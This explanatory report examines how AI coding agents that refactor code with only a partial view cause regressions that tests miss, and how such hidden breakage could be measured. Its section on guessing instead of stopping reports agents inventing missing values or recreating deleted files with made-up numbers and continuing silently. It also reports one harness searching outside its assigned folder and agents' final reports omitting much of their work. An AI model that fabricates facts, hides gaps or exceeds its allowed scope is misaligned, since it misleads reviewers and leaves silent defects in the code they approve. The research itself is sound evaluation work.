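# Measuring hidden breakage when AI agents refactor code they have only partly seen

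## What is hidden breakage, and how does a partial view of the code cause it?

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. One common task is refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its outward behaviour, such as by renaming a function or replacing several copies of a calculation with one. Large codebases have hundreds of thousands of lines or more, and an agent usually reads only some of them before editing. If code it never read relied on something it changed, that code may now behave differently while every test still passes. A regression is something that worked before a change but not after it. Hidden breakage is a regression that no check available to the agent or its reviewer reveals when the reviewer accepts the change.

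Agents refactor often. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) by agents in open-source Java projects and found that the agent explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. The two most frequent operations were small, renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%), but higher-level restructuring made up 52.4% of the total. That share matters because an agent can tell whether renaming a local variable is safe by reading a few lines, but to tell whether changing a function used throughout the program is safe, it has to check every place that uses the function.

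### What refactoring promises

Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes a refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". Opdyke (1992), in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, defined a set of restructuring operations that preserve behaviour provided that certain preconditions hold. For most of these operations, this is almost trivial to prove. For a few, at least one precondition is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every program whether it holds. Any human or machine that refactors code therefore relies on facts about the rest of the program and has to obtain them.

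### How an agent comes to have a partial view

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to print a file. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message and no tool request.

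Apart from what it learned in training, the model's only information about a codebase is what the user and earlier tool calls have put into its input text. The length of that text is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call to the model can take, counting both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the conversation, once it passes a threshold, with a shorter list of items meant to represent it.

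An agent has a partial view when it edits code without all the facts that determine whether the edit is correct. It may never have opened the relevant file, or it may have opened the file early on and lost the relevant line in compaction. The fact may also be outside the codebase, in a setting on a production server. Whether a view is partial depends on the edit. An agent that has read one file out of a thousand has everything it needs to rename a variable that only this file uses. But if it is changing a function, its view is still partial after 999 files if the last one contains a caller, which is code that uses the function.

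### The get_rate example

Suppose a billing system has a function, `get_rate(code)`, that looks up an exchange rate and returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value", when it does not know the currency. Programmers keep forgetting to check for `None`, so someone asks an agent to make the function raise an exception instead and to keep the billing system working as before. An exception is an error that interrupts the program unless the calling code catches it.

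```python
# before
def get_rate(code):
    return RATES.get(code)    # None for an unknown currency

# after
def get_rate(code):
    return RATES[code]        # raises KeyError for an unknown currency
```

The agent searches the codebase for the text `get_rate`, finds three callers, and rewrites each one to catch the exception and then do what it used to do when it got `None`. The agent then runs the project's 40 tests, and they all pass.

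There is a fourth caller, a job that sends out invoices every night. It builds the function's name from a configuration file, so the text `get_rate` appears nowhere in it:

```python
lookup = getattr(rates, "get_" + config["lookup"])   # config: lookup = "rate"

for invoice in pending:
    try:
        rate = lookup(invoice.currency)
        if rate is None:
            rate = DEFAULT_RATE
        send(invoice, rate)
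    except Exception:
        continue              # one bad invoice must not stop the others
```

Before the change, a customer with an unlisted currency received an invoice at the default rate. Now the lookup raises an exception, the job catches it, and the customer receives no invoice. Nobody edited the invoice job, so it does not appear among the changed files a reviewer would read. The agent did not know that the job reaches `get_rate` through the configuration file, or that it relies on getting `None` back.

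A partial view is only one cause of such failures. The built-in refactoring commands in programming environments such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA work on the whole program, and they also introduce bugs. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) assembled 226 reported bugs of this kind, in Java example programs that averaged 10.8 lines. One program prints the first element of an array if a condition holds, and otherwise prints "ok". IntelliJ IDEA moved the printing into a new method and passed the array element as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it makes the call, and the array was empty, so the program crashed instead of printing "ok". Experienced IntelliJ developers did not at first understand the report, even though the whole program was visible. Because such errors occur even with a full view, a raw count of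 hidden breakage in agents' work would mix failures caused by missing facts with mistakes about facts the agent had. Only experiments that withhold or supply the relevant fact can separate the two.

### Why passing tests is evidence and not proof

A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and check the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether the result is right, such as an expected value that a programmer wrote down or a human judge. Regression testing, which means rerunning tests after a change, assumes that the previous version of the program can serve as the oracle for whatever it already did. Refactoring suits this assumption unusually well because the new program is supposed to do exactly what the old one did.

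Barr and colleagues also describe implicit oracles, which need no knowledge of what a program is for. A crash, for instance, is nearly always a fault. The exception in the billing system would have been such a signal, but the job's `except` clause, added for a sensible reason, suppresses it.

The limits of testing are easier to see with a little notation. Let P be the old program and P′ the new one, let X be the set of situations in which the program may have to run (inputs, stored data, configuration), and let B(P, x) be everything an observer records when P runs in situation x. The refactoring has preserved behaviour if

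B(P, x) = B(P′, x) for every x in X.

A test covers one x, or a few, and compares some part of B(P′, x) with an expected value. Tests can therefore miss breakage in two ways. First, there may be no test for the situation that matters. For example, none of the 40 tests gives the invoice job an unknown currency. Second, a test may cover that situation but check the wrong thing. A test that gave the job an unknown currency and checked only that the job finished without an error would pass both before and after the change.

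Adding tests helps, but X is usually far too large to cover. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. If currency codes are three capital letters, there are only 17,576 of them, and a test could run `get_rate` on each. That test would confirm that the new function does what the agent intended, but it would not check the invoice job, where the fault lies.

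The same caution applies to agents. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 research and supporting records and concluded that passing tests does not by itself establish that two programs behave alike. The 40 passes still rule out a misspelt name or a wrong rate wherever a test would have caught it, and how much more they rule out depends on what the tests cover.

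*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (August 2026) reports on an agent that changed 189 files in a 717,000-line codebase, with no human reading the code. A manual trial found no defect, a large existing test suite showed no regression, and no bug turned up in roughly thirty further sessions of use. These results make widespread damage unlikely, but they do not rule out hidden breakage. If the thirty sessions are treated as independent samples of ordinary use, they are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a fault that appears in nearly one session in ten. They also put no limit on how often a fault could occur on a path they never took, such as the nightly invoice job, which someone working at the screen would not trigger.

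### Four outcomes

A refactoring run can end in four ways that an evaluation should keep apart.

| Outcome | In the get_rate example | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour preserved | The agent finds the invoice job and makes it use the default rate when the exception arrives | 40 tests pass |
| Visible failure | The agent forgets one of the three ordinary callers, and a test covers it | A test fails |
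| Hidden breakage | The invoice job silently skips invoices | 40 tests pass |
| Stop or report | The agent writes that the invoice job builds function names from configuration and that it could not tell which functions this reaches | A question, or 40 passes with a named gap |

Hidden breakage is hard to measure because it looks the same to a reviewer as preserved behaviour. Measuring it requires someone who knows more than the reviewer did.

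Whether a breakage is hidden depends on the checks as much as on the change. If a 41st test ran the invoice job on an unknown currency and counted the invoices, the same edit would cause a visible failure. The missing test can be short. Of the 226 bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected, 185 left a program that no longer compiled (it could not be translated into runnable form, which nobody can overlook), and 41 left one that compiled but behaved differently. For each of the 41, the researchers supplied a test that exposes the difference, and these tests averaged 15 lines. The proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind of bug occurs, because the collection contains only bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

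Checks that read the code without running it can also miss breakage. *REFINE* (2026), which describes a refactoring system made of several language-model agents, checks whether features such as public method signatures and exception handling survive a change. It treats the results as evidence about risk, not as proof that behaviour is the same. Such a check would find the invoice job's exception handling intact, because nobody changed it.

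The fourth outcome needs a rule, because an agent can report a gap and break something in the same run. Bolin notes that a turn always ends with a message to the user, which may be a follow-up question, so the agent always has a chance to report what it didn't check. A sensible rule is to count a report only if it names the unchecked thing specifically enough for a reviewer to find it. For example, "Callers that build the function's name at run time may still expect `None`" is specific enough. A generic warning such as "Please test thoroughly before deployment" should not count, because an agent could add it to all its work and never be found to have caused hidden breakage.

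Incomplete refactoring and poor style are easy to confuse with breakage. In an incomplete refactoring, the agent leaves old code in place, such as a second copy of the lookup that still returns `None` and that one caller still uses. Poor style includes confusing names and needless duplication. Both faults make later work harder, and a leftover copy may well cause a regression later, but neither necessarily changes what the program does now. Preserving behaviour is also not enough to count as refactoring, since an agent can do that by editing nothing, which is why Liang and colleagues require a structural aim as well. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks behaviour with tests and separately judges maintainability and leftover code against written criteria. An agent must satisfy both to pass a task, so readers cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether a failed task broke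 the program or failed only the written criteria.

### What counts as behaviour

This depends on what goes into B, the record of what an observer can see. Taken literally, "observable behaviour" includes almost everything. Barr and colleagues count execution time, the state of a database, power consumption and the heat a machine gives off as possible observations. The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* acknowledges that, on a strict enough reading, nearly any non-trivial edit risks changing something observable, so hardly anything would qualify as a refactoring.

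Researchers therefore draw a boundary and require only the behaviour visible from outside it to stay the same. Gheyi and colleagues run the same client code (code that uses the program from outside) against both versions and require the same return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state. This definition is precise and testable, but it makes whether the change to `get_rate` counts as a refactoring depend on who calls the function. If another company's software calls it directly, replacing `None` with an exception changes behaviour, so the task was never a refactoring. If only the billing system calls it, the boundary runs around the billing system, the function is an internal detail, and the system must still send the same invoices for the same amounts.

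Their boundary leaves out speed. *FrontierRefactor* (October 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to restructure code so that it runs faster, found that 208 submissions (19.3%) ran slower than the original. In one of them, a write buffer kept its exact semantics but ran at 0.94 to 0.95 times the original speed. In another, a dictionary lookup still resolved its entries correctly but ran at 0.44 times the original speed. Few users would notice the first slowdown, but the second would be a regression for any service that has to answer within a fixed time, and comparing outputs alone would not detect it. Because these tasks were about speed, the 19.3% does not show how often ordinary refactoring slows a program down.

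Concurrent programs, in which several activities run at once, can give different results on different runs. Comparing one run of the old version with one run of the new is therefore not enough, and B has to stand for the range of possible results. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* describes a program that sets x to 1, does some unrelated work and then copies x into y. Another activity may set x to 2 during that work, so y sometimes ends up as 2. If a refactoring moves the copy before the unrelated work, y never ends up as 2. The change is arguably valid, because nobody could rely on getting 2 on a particular run, but a user might still be surprised that it never happens.

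Code can also come to depend on behaviour that was never guaranteed. Google's book on software engineering calls this Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe. Its example is the order in which a program lists the elements of a hash-based set. The data structure guarantees no particular order, but programmers come to rely on the order they see. If a library writes such a set into a message, the program that receives the message may come to depend on the order without anyone intending it. Files that one program writes for another carry the same risk. Some languages shuffle the order to discourage this, and some code now uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers.

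Hyrum's law means that no boundary will satisfy every user, so drawing one is partly a decision about which users' dependencies to protect. For the billing system, a reasonable list would include the invoices and their amounts, the layout of the file that the accounting software imports, the errors that staff see, and the job finishing before morning. It might leave out the wording of debugging messages, in which case breaking a colleague's script that reads them would not count as a regression. Whoever evaluates an agent has to write this list before the run, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an inconvenient difference as harmless or to count a harmless one as breakage.

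## What do agents do when a fact they need is out of view?

The billing agent missed the invoice job because it searched for a name that the job did not contain. Agents also miss relevant code because repositories are too large to read, because long runs discard earlier material, and because files change after an agent has read them.

*SWE-bench* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a codebase and a real issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 popular Python projects, and tests the change it makes. Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Skip the Compressor* that these codebases average 3,010 files, not counting tests, and 438,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, an average-sized one would take over four million tokens, so an agent has to choose what to read.

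An agent usually chooses what to read by searching. Yang and colleagues tested three methods that rank code by its similarity to the text of an issue, using 300 recent issues from Python projects. On more than a quarter of the issues, each method filled its allotted space without including any file that needed editing. One issue consisted of a shell script that ran two commands of a data-versioning tool. Two of the methods returned test files that used similar commands and missed the file with the fault. An agent can search again with different words, whereas these methods searched only once. However, an issue at least describes the faulty behaviour, while a request to change `get_rate` doesn't mention the invoice job.

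In long runs, agents can also lose facts through compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Besides Codex, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists Aider, OpenHands and Gemini CLI among the agents that do this automatically at a token threshold, and according to *Slipstream* (2026) agent systems do it well before the window is full. *KVMem* (2026) explains that the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what later steps will need. If two runs differ only in whether the invoice job expects `None`, and both produce the same summary, the model cannot tell from the summary alone which run it is in. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works on the output of the previous one, so it can only discard more. The agent can still reopen the file, but it will do so only if something prompts it to.

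Prose summaries of code leave out many details of how the code behaves. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) asked a model 45 questions about how 15 Python classes behave. The model answered 27 correctly when given the source code, but only 4 when given prose summaries about a sixth as long. Summaries written by a much stronger model were no more useful than those written by a small one.

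Finally, an agent may rely on the version of a file it read earlier, even though it or another agent has since edited the file. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues call this a stale read in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026). Nothing in the agent's context marks the old text as out of date. The researchers show how to detect stale reads from a suitable log, but do not estimate how often they happen.

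### Coherence debt

Mohammadi and colleagues count the facts an agent lacks when it makes an edit, and call the total coherence debt. For an edit e,

D(e) = |C(e) \ (R ∪ K)|

where C(e) is the set of facts that must be right for the edit to be correct, R is the set of facts in the agent's current context, and K is the set that the model remembers from training. The backslash removes from C(e) everything in R or K, and the bars count what remains.

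The billing agent lacked two facts about the invoice job: how it reaches `get_rate` and what the job expects back. No model would have learned about a private billing system in training, so the debt was 2. That number depends on how finely one divides knowledge into facts and on the solution the agent chooses. An agent that left `get_rate` alone and added a second function that raises the exception would have needed neither fact.

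### Supplying and withholding facts

According to the formula, a model can get a fact from either context or memory. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues (August 2026) invented four programming libraries and asked models to move code from the old version of each to the new one. Twelve automatic checks determined whether the result followed the new rules, for example whether `strict = True` had become `mode = 'strict'`. In 154 trials across seven model families, the models saw only a description of the task, with no files or tools, and every trial scored 0 out of 12. In 300 trials with five of the families, the prompt also contained the change log and the source files, and 299 trials passed at least 9 of the 12 checks, including 213 that passed all 12.

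Together, the two results show that the models failed because they lacked facts, since the same tasks became easy once they had them. Neither result is surprising by itself, because nobody can guess invented rules and a capable model should follow rules it is given.

The researchers then tested Pydantic, a real Python library that was probably in the models' training data. The task was to move two applications to Pydantic's second version, and 79 tests checked the result. When the models saw no files, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 tests. When the researchers renamed the library's classes and functions but kept their behaviour, 66 of 70 trials, across all seven families, passed the same 24 tests. Those 24 covered ordinary application code that did not depend on the new names.

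Models can also get a fact wrong by relying on memory. In a variant that renamed only some of 19 names and told the models the new ones, the models often reverted to the originals. With five names changed, they used 30% of them correctly. With ten, they used 18% correctly, and for 35% they mixed the old and new names in the same code. Models could make the same mistake with a company's modified copy of a well-known library.

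The withholding experiment comes closest to the invoice job. Each task contained eight groups of three Python files, and each group depended on a random number stored in one place. Four tests, hidden from the agent, covered each group. The researchers removed the number from 0, 2, 4, 6 or all 8 groups, either by deleting the file that held it or by replacing the file's contents with filler. The median trial passed all 32 tests when no numbers were missing, and the median fell by four tests for each number removed.

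The agents could not have passed those tests, because nobody can guess a random number, but they got everything else right. In a large refactoring, one missing fact may likewise leave the rest of the work correct, which gives a reviewer less reason to suspect a fault.

More effort did not make up for missing facts. Five combinations of model and harness (the software around the model) differed 12.5-fold in how many tokens they used when all the facts were available. With half the facts missing, all five passed between 50% and 53% of the tests.

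Models could still use facts that stayed in context. They used a supplied number equally well when up to 128,000 characters of unrelated text separated it from the edit. In seven long runs, an agent read sixteen rules once and followed them for up to 96 further tasks. None of these runs was long enough to push a fact out of the context window, so they don't measure how much harm compaction does.

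### Guessing instead of stopping

An agent that lacks a number can leave the affected code unwritten and say what is missing. Most of the agents in these trials instead carried on by writing placeholders, making up values, or recreating the deleted file with an invented number in it. One agent created all eight missing files and continued as if nothing had happened.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much this varied by withholding all eight numbers and checking whether the agent, in its final message, said it could not proceed or asked for the missing value.

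| Model and harness | Trials | Said it was blocked | Recreated the missing file | Otherwise carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 (25%) | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 8 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 6 |

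The individual rates are rough because there were so few trials. Eight out of eight, for example, is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of about two in three. But the first four models ran in the same harness, so the harness cannot explain the differences among them. The GLM-5.2 row deserves less weight because, in a related experiment, opencode looked for its task outside the folder it had been given.

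These agents also had a strong hint, since a file they needed was plainly missing, whereas nothing pointed the billing agent to a fourth caller. Agents probably report gaps without such a hint much less often than the table suggests.

Whether a response counts as guessing depends on the definition. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of agents on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from those that proceed while asking, proceed but flag their assumptions, or proceed and treat their assumptions as established. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is stricter and does not count an agent as abstaining if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards. That rule suits an agent booking a flight, because the booking takes effect at once. A code change usually waits for review, so a specific warning in the final message still lets the reviewer check the assumption first. A measure of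 hidden breakage should therefore count only unflagged assumptions.

Agents' final messages omit a good deal. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posed 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record of the run answered 92.7% correctly, while readers with only the agent's reports to the user answered 52.0% correctly. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking an agent what it assumed than by reading its summary.

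Agents can also go wrong when the right fact is in view. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote coding standards that contradicted working code in the same repository. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written standard, even when it called for worse code, such as handling money with floating-point division, which can introduce rounding errors. In another experiment, agents chose the better form every time when the standard was correct, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard was out of date. Coherence debt does not capture this failure, because the correct fact was available in the code.

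### How much of the relevant code do agents inspect?

In these experiments the researchers knew which facts each edit needed because they had built the tasks. *ContextBench* (2026) attempts to identify the code needed to fix issues in real projects, covering 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Annotators started from the reference patch, which is the human developer's fix, and traced the code it depends on. They then gave only that code to a strong model such as GPT-5, and accepted the selection as sufficient if at least one of several attempts at a fix passed the tests. A second annotator removed anything redundant. If the model kept failing, three annotators decided on the selection together.

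The benchmark's software records every stretch of code an agent opens, with its file and line numbers, and compares it with the annotated code. Recall is the share of the annotated code that the agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened code that was annotated. The results below, from February 2026, cover a 500-task subset on which every model used the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's change passed every required test.

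| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

Even the best of these models left over a quarter of the relevant files and about two fifths of the relevant lines unopened. The four models rank in the same order by file recall as by resolve rate. This is only weak evidence that finding more of the relevant code helps a model fix the problem, because there are just four models and a stronger model is likely to be better at both. More elaborate search tools made little difference to resolve rates, which ranged only from 45.2% to 51.2% across five harnesses running GPT-5.

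Agents also failed to use some of the context they retrieved. By the benchmark's measure, they dropped between 18% (GPT-5) and 44% (Devstral 2) of it before the final patch.

An agent could have high recall on this benchmark and still cause hidden breakage. The annotators marked the code that a correct fix depends on, but a faulty fix could break code they didn't mark, so an agent could open every marked line without seeing a caller like the invoice job.

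### When more context does not help

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 resolved 49.3% of their 300 issues when they supplied the files that needed editing, and 8.7% when they supplied no source code. When they supplied a similar amount of code chosen by text similarity, it resolved between 22.7% and 34.3%. Its success therefore depended heavily on both whether it saw source code and which code it saw.

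Once a model has the code it must edit, the surrounding code may add little. Sam-Bodden took 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. Each task's reference patch changes at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 19 tasks when it saw those files in full, 23 when it saw the code to be edited plus an outline of the rest, and 25 when it saw only the code to be edited. Before collecting data, Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outline would help. The gap between 23 and 25 is well within the noise, since repeating one condition with identical settings changed the outcome on 6 of the 70 tasks.

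This null result has a narrow scope. The model did not have to search, because Sam-Bodden gave it the right files, and in the two shortened conditions the selection was also a hint about where to edit. The model could not run tests or open anything else. Success meant passing the benchmark's tests, so a change that broke an untested caller would still have passed.

Agents also fail after finding the right place to edit. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models. In 60% to 69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified with two common harnesses, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the reference patch changes. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference patch and later overwrote it.

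Poor search therefore cannot explain every failure. But "the right place" here means only the functions that the human developer changed, about two per task. An agent can edit the right function without reading its callers, as the billing agent did. The share of failures that involve poor search also varies between benchmarks. In one harness, GPT-5 had opened fewer than half of the right files or functions in 11% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified and in 60% of its failures on PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages.

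### Why counting files read is a poor measure

Mohammadi and colleagues tried to measure from an agent's log how partial its view was. They listed the files connected to an edit, treating two files as connected if one imports (loads) the other, and checked how many of them the agent had recently read. On SWE-bench Verified, this score was no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Given one of each, the successful run had the higher score about 49% of the time.

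One likely reason is that models have memorized these projects. *SWE-bench* draws on popular repositories, whose code and past fixes are public. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models identified the file containing the bug with up to 76% accuracy from the issue text alone.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this familiarity by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code, without changing what the programs do. In results from September 2026, resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the smallest drop. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest, measured on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of memorisation. In the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail,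 over 80% of the additional actions on the disguised repositories went into exploring the code. On one issue in Django, a web framework, an agent took 217 actions on the disguised version, compared with 37 on the original, and arrived at the same patch.

To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. That rate was low enough to limit how far it could fall, but the result still favours memory as the explanation.

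In terms of coherence debt, the agent already has some of the facts in K and does not need to read them. Two agents can make the same correct edit, one after reading a file and the other from memory, and counting only the files read would make the second agent appear to lack facts it had. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a measure based only on reads overstates the number of missing facts by exactly the number that memory supplies. They do not claim that memory explains their null result on SWE-bench, because imports may also be a poor guide to which files matter for a given issue.

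Read counts can also make an agent look better informed than it is. A file opened early in a run still counts as read after compaction has dropped its contents. In the withholding experiments, agents that recreated a deleted file and then read it earned a perfect score even though none of the required facts existed. Reads of the withheld files went up as the researchers removed more facts, because the agents kept looking for them.

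Reading many files can be a sign of trouble in ordinary runs too. Oderinwale (2026, *Agent trajectories as programs*) compared older agents on SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 opened the most files per task, 2.41 on average, but resolved only 24% of its tasks, compared with 59% for Claude 4. For most models, opening more files beyond a certain number was associated with failure. Task difficulty affects both how much an agent reads and whether it succeeds, so the link SWE Atlas reports between searching and successful refactoring does not show that searching caused the success.

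A log of the files an agent read is still useful for finding possible gaps in what the agent knew. If it never opened a relevant file in a private codebase that no model has memorised, the agent probably lacked the facts in that file. But to measure the effect of a partial view, the evaluator has to know which facts an edit needs, control whether the agent can obtain them, and examine the code it writes.

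Finding those facts in an existing codebase is also hard. Mohammadi and colleagues planted dependencies in a set of tasks, and following imports revealed 40% of them. Looking up every name that an edit used revealed all of them, but only 4% of the links it returned were real dependencies. The researchers deliberately included dependencies that leave no trace in import statements, as the invoice job's dependency on `get_rate` does, so the 40% is not an estimate for ordinary code.

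## How can one work out which code a change affects?

To tell whether an agent had the facts it needed, an evaluator has to know which code depends on the edited code. Software engineers call this problem change impact analysis. *Towards rational and minimal change propagation in model evolution* (2014) quotes Bohner and Arnold's classic definition, which covers identifying the potential consequences of a change and estimating what else needs modifying to carry it out. These can differ, as when the change to `get_rate` affects the invoice job but a developer who has never heard of the job doesn't modify it.

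### Estimated and actual impact sets

An analysis produces an estimated impact set E, the parts of the program that it predicts the change will affect. The actual impact set A holds the parts that the change really affects. Precision and recall, which ContextBench applies to the code an agent opens, can also compare these two sets:

precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ A| / |A|

Here E ∩ A contains the places that are both predicted and truly affected.

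In the billing system, A consists of the four callers of `get_rate`. Text search finds three of them and nothing else. A broader analysis might also flag any code that uses the `rates` module or builds function names at run time. Suppose it flags 12 places, including all four callers.

| Method | Places flagged | True callers found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
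| Broad analysis | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Researchers often combine the two ratios into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Text search gets 0.86 and the broad analysis 0.50, although only the broad analysis finds the invoice job. F1 is therefore a poor guide to finding hidden breakage, because missing a caller that may break is worse than spending some time reading a false alarm.

Both ratios also require knowing A, but nobody has the full list for real projects. Researchers use a substitute, such as the tests that fail after a change, expert judgement, or the other code that a developer changed in the same commit.

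### Analysing the code without running it

Static analysis examines source code without running it. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) describes two common maps of a codebase. A call graph has an arrow from each function to the functions it calls. A dependency graph is coarser and links two files when one imports the other. To estimate what a change to a function affects, an analysis follows the arrows backwards to its callers, then to their callers, and so on.

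Call graphs can miss calls made by reflection, which means finding a function by name at run time, as the invoice job does with `getattr`. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) gives an example in which one method calls a multiplication method by reflection. The graph has no arrow between them, so the analysis never reaches the caller. If the invoice job imports `rates` directly, a file-level graph would link the two files, but it would also link every other file that imports `rates` and wouldn't show which function each one uses.

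Another problem is dynamic dispatch, where the same line of code can run different functions depending on the type of object it receives. If the billing system had one class for live rates and another for saved rates, each with its own `get_rate` method, it might not be clear from the text of a call which method runs. An analysis can add an arrow to every method that might run, which raises recall but causes more false alarms.

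Musco and colleagues measured this trade-off on 10 Java projects. They planted about 17,000 small bugs, one at a time, and compared the tests that failed with those that a call graph connected to the bug. Adding arrows for inheritance and shared data fields made the predictions more complete, but the most basic graph had the best balance of precision and recall. They counted only failing tests as actual effects, so the experiment could not measure breakage that no test detects, which is the subject of this report.

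Static impact sets can be very large. Chianti, a Java tool from 2004, splits the difference between two versions of a program into small changes and works out which tests they might affect. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) reports that Chianti found changes to the program Daikon affected 52% of its unit tests on average. *TDAD* (2026) uses a similar idea to tell coding agents which tests to check.

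Program slicing works at the level of single statements. A forward slice from a value contains every statement that the value can influence. In the invoice job, a slice from the result of `lookup` would include the check for `None`, the default rate and the call to `send`, and so show what the job needs `lookup` to return. But a slice that starts inside `get_rate` reaches the job only if the analysis has already identified the job as a caller of `get_rate`.

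Agents can get some of this information from a language server, the program that answers requests such as "find references" in a code editor. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) found that pyright, a language server for Python, returned only a function's own definition in response to a request for its references until something opened the files that used the function. An agent could easily conclude that the function had no callers. On renaming tasks, agents restricted to text search covered every call site, while agents using the language server covered 93.0% or 95.8%, depending on the setup. Renaming suits text search unusually well because the old name normally appears wherever an edit is needed.

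Giving agents a code-graph tool doesn't ensure that they use it to find the code a change affects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents given such a tool used it on 74% to 97.5% of tasks, but mostly to read source code or locate a name. Only 0.56% to 7.15% of their queries asked about callers, callees or the impact of a change. In a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that an agent with an optional call-graph tool mostly used plain text search instead. Agents may, however, ask about callers more often when refactoring than when fixing issues.

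### Recording what happens at run time

Dynamic analysis runs the program and records which parts interact. It can follow links that are hard to see in the source, including those made through reflection. If any of the 40 tests ran the invoice job, even with an ordinary currency that didn't trigger the fault, a trace would show the job calling `get_rate`. If no test ran the job, the trace would not include it.

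*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) introduces a tracer that records direct calls, callbacks, events, timers and shared data. In one example, a function emits an event, a second function responds by setting a timer, and the timer later starts a third. None calls the next directly, but the tracer connects all three as long as the tests run the whole chain.

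### Using the project's history

Another approach is to look for code that developers have tended to change together. Suppose ten past commits changed `get_rate` and six of those also changed the invoice job. The pair has a support of 6, the number of commits that changed both, and a confidence of 6/10, the share of `get_rate` commits that also changed the job. A tool would recommend checking the job if both numbers passed its thresholds. This approach needs no call graph, but it can't find a job that nobody has touched since writing it.

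Tavakoli and Alimadadi compared history with run-time traces on 50 past commits from 10 Node.js projects. Two investigators decided which functions deserved inspection after each commit. Of the relevant functions among the 60 highest-ranked suggestions from each method, history alone found 41.7%, traces alone found 35.5%, and both methods found only 22.0%.

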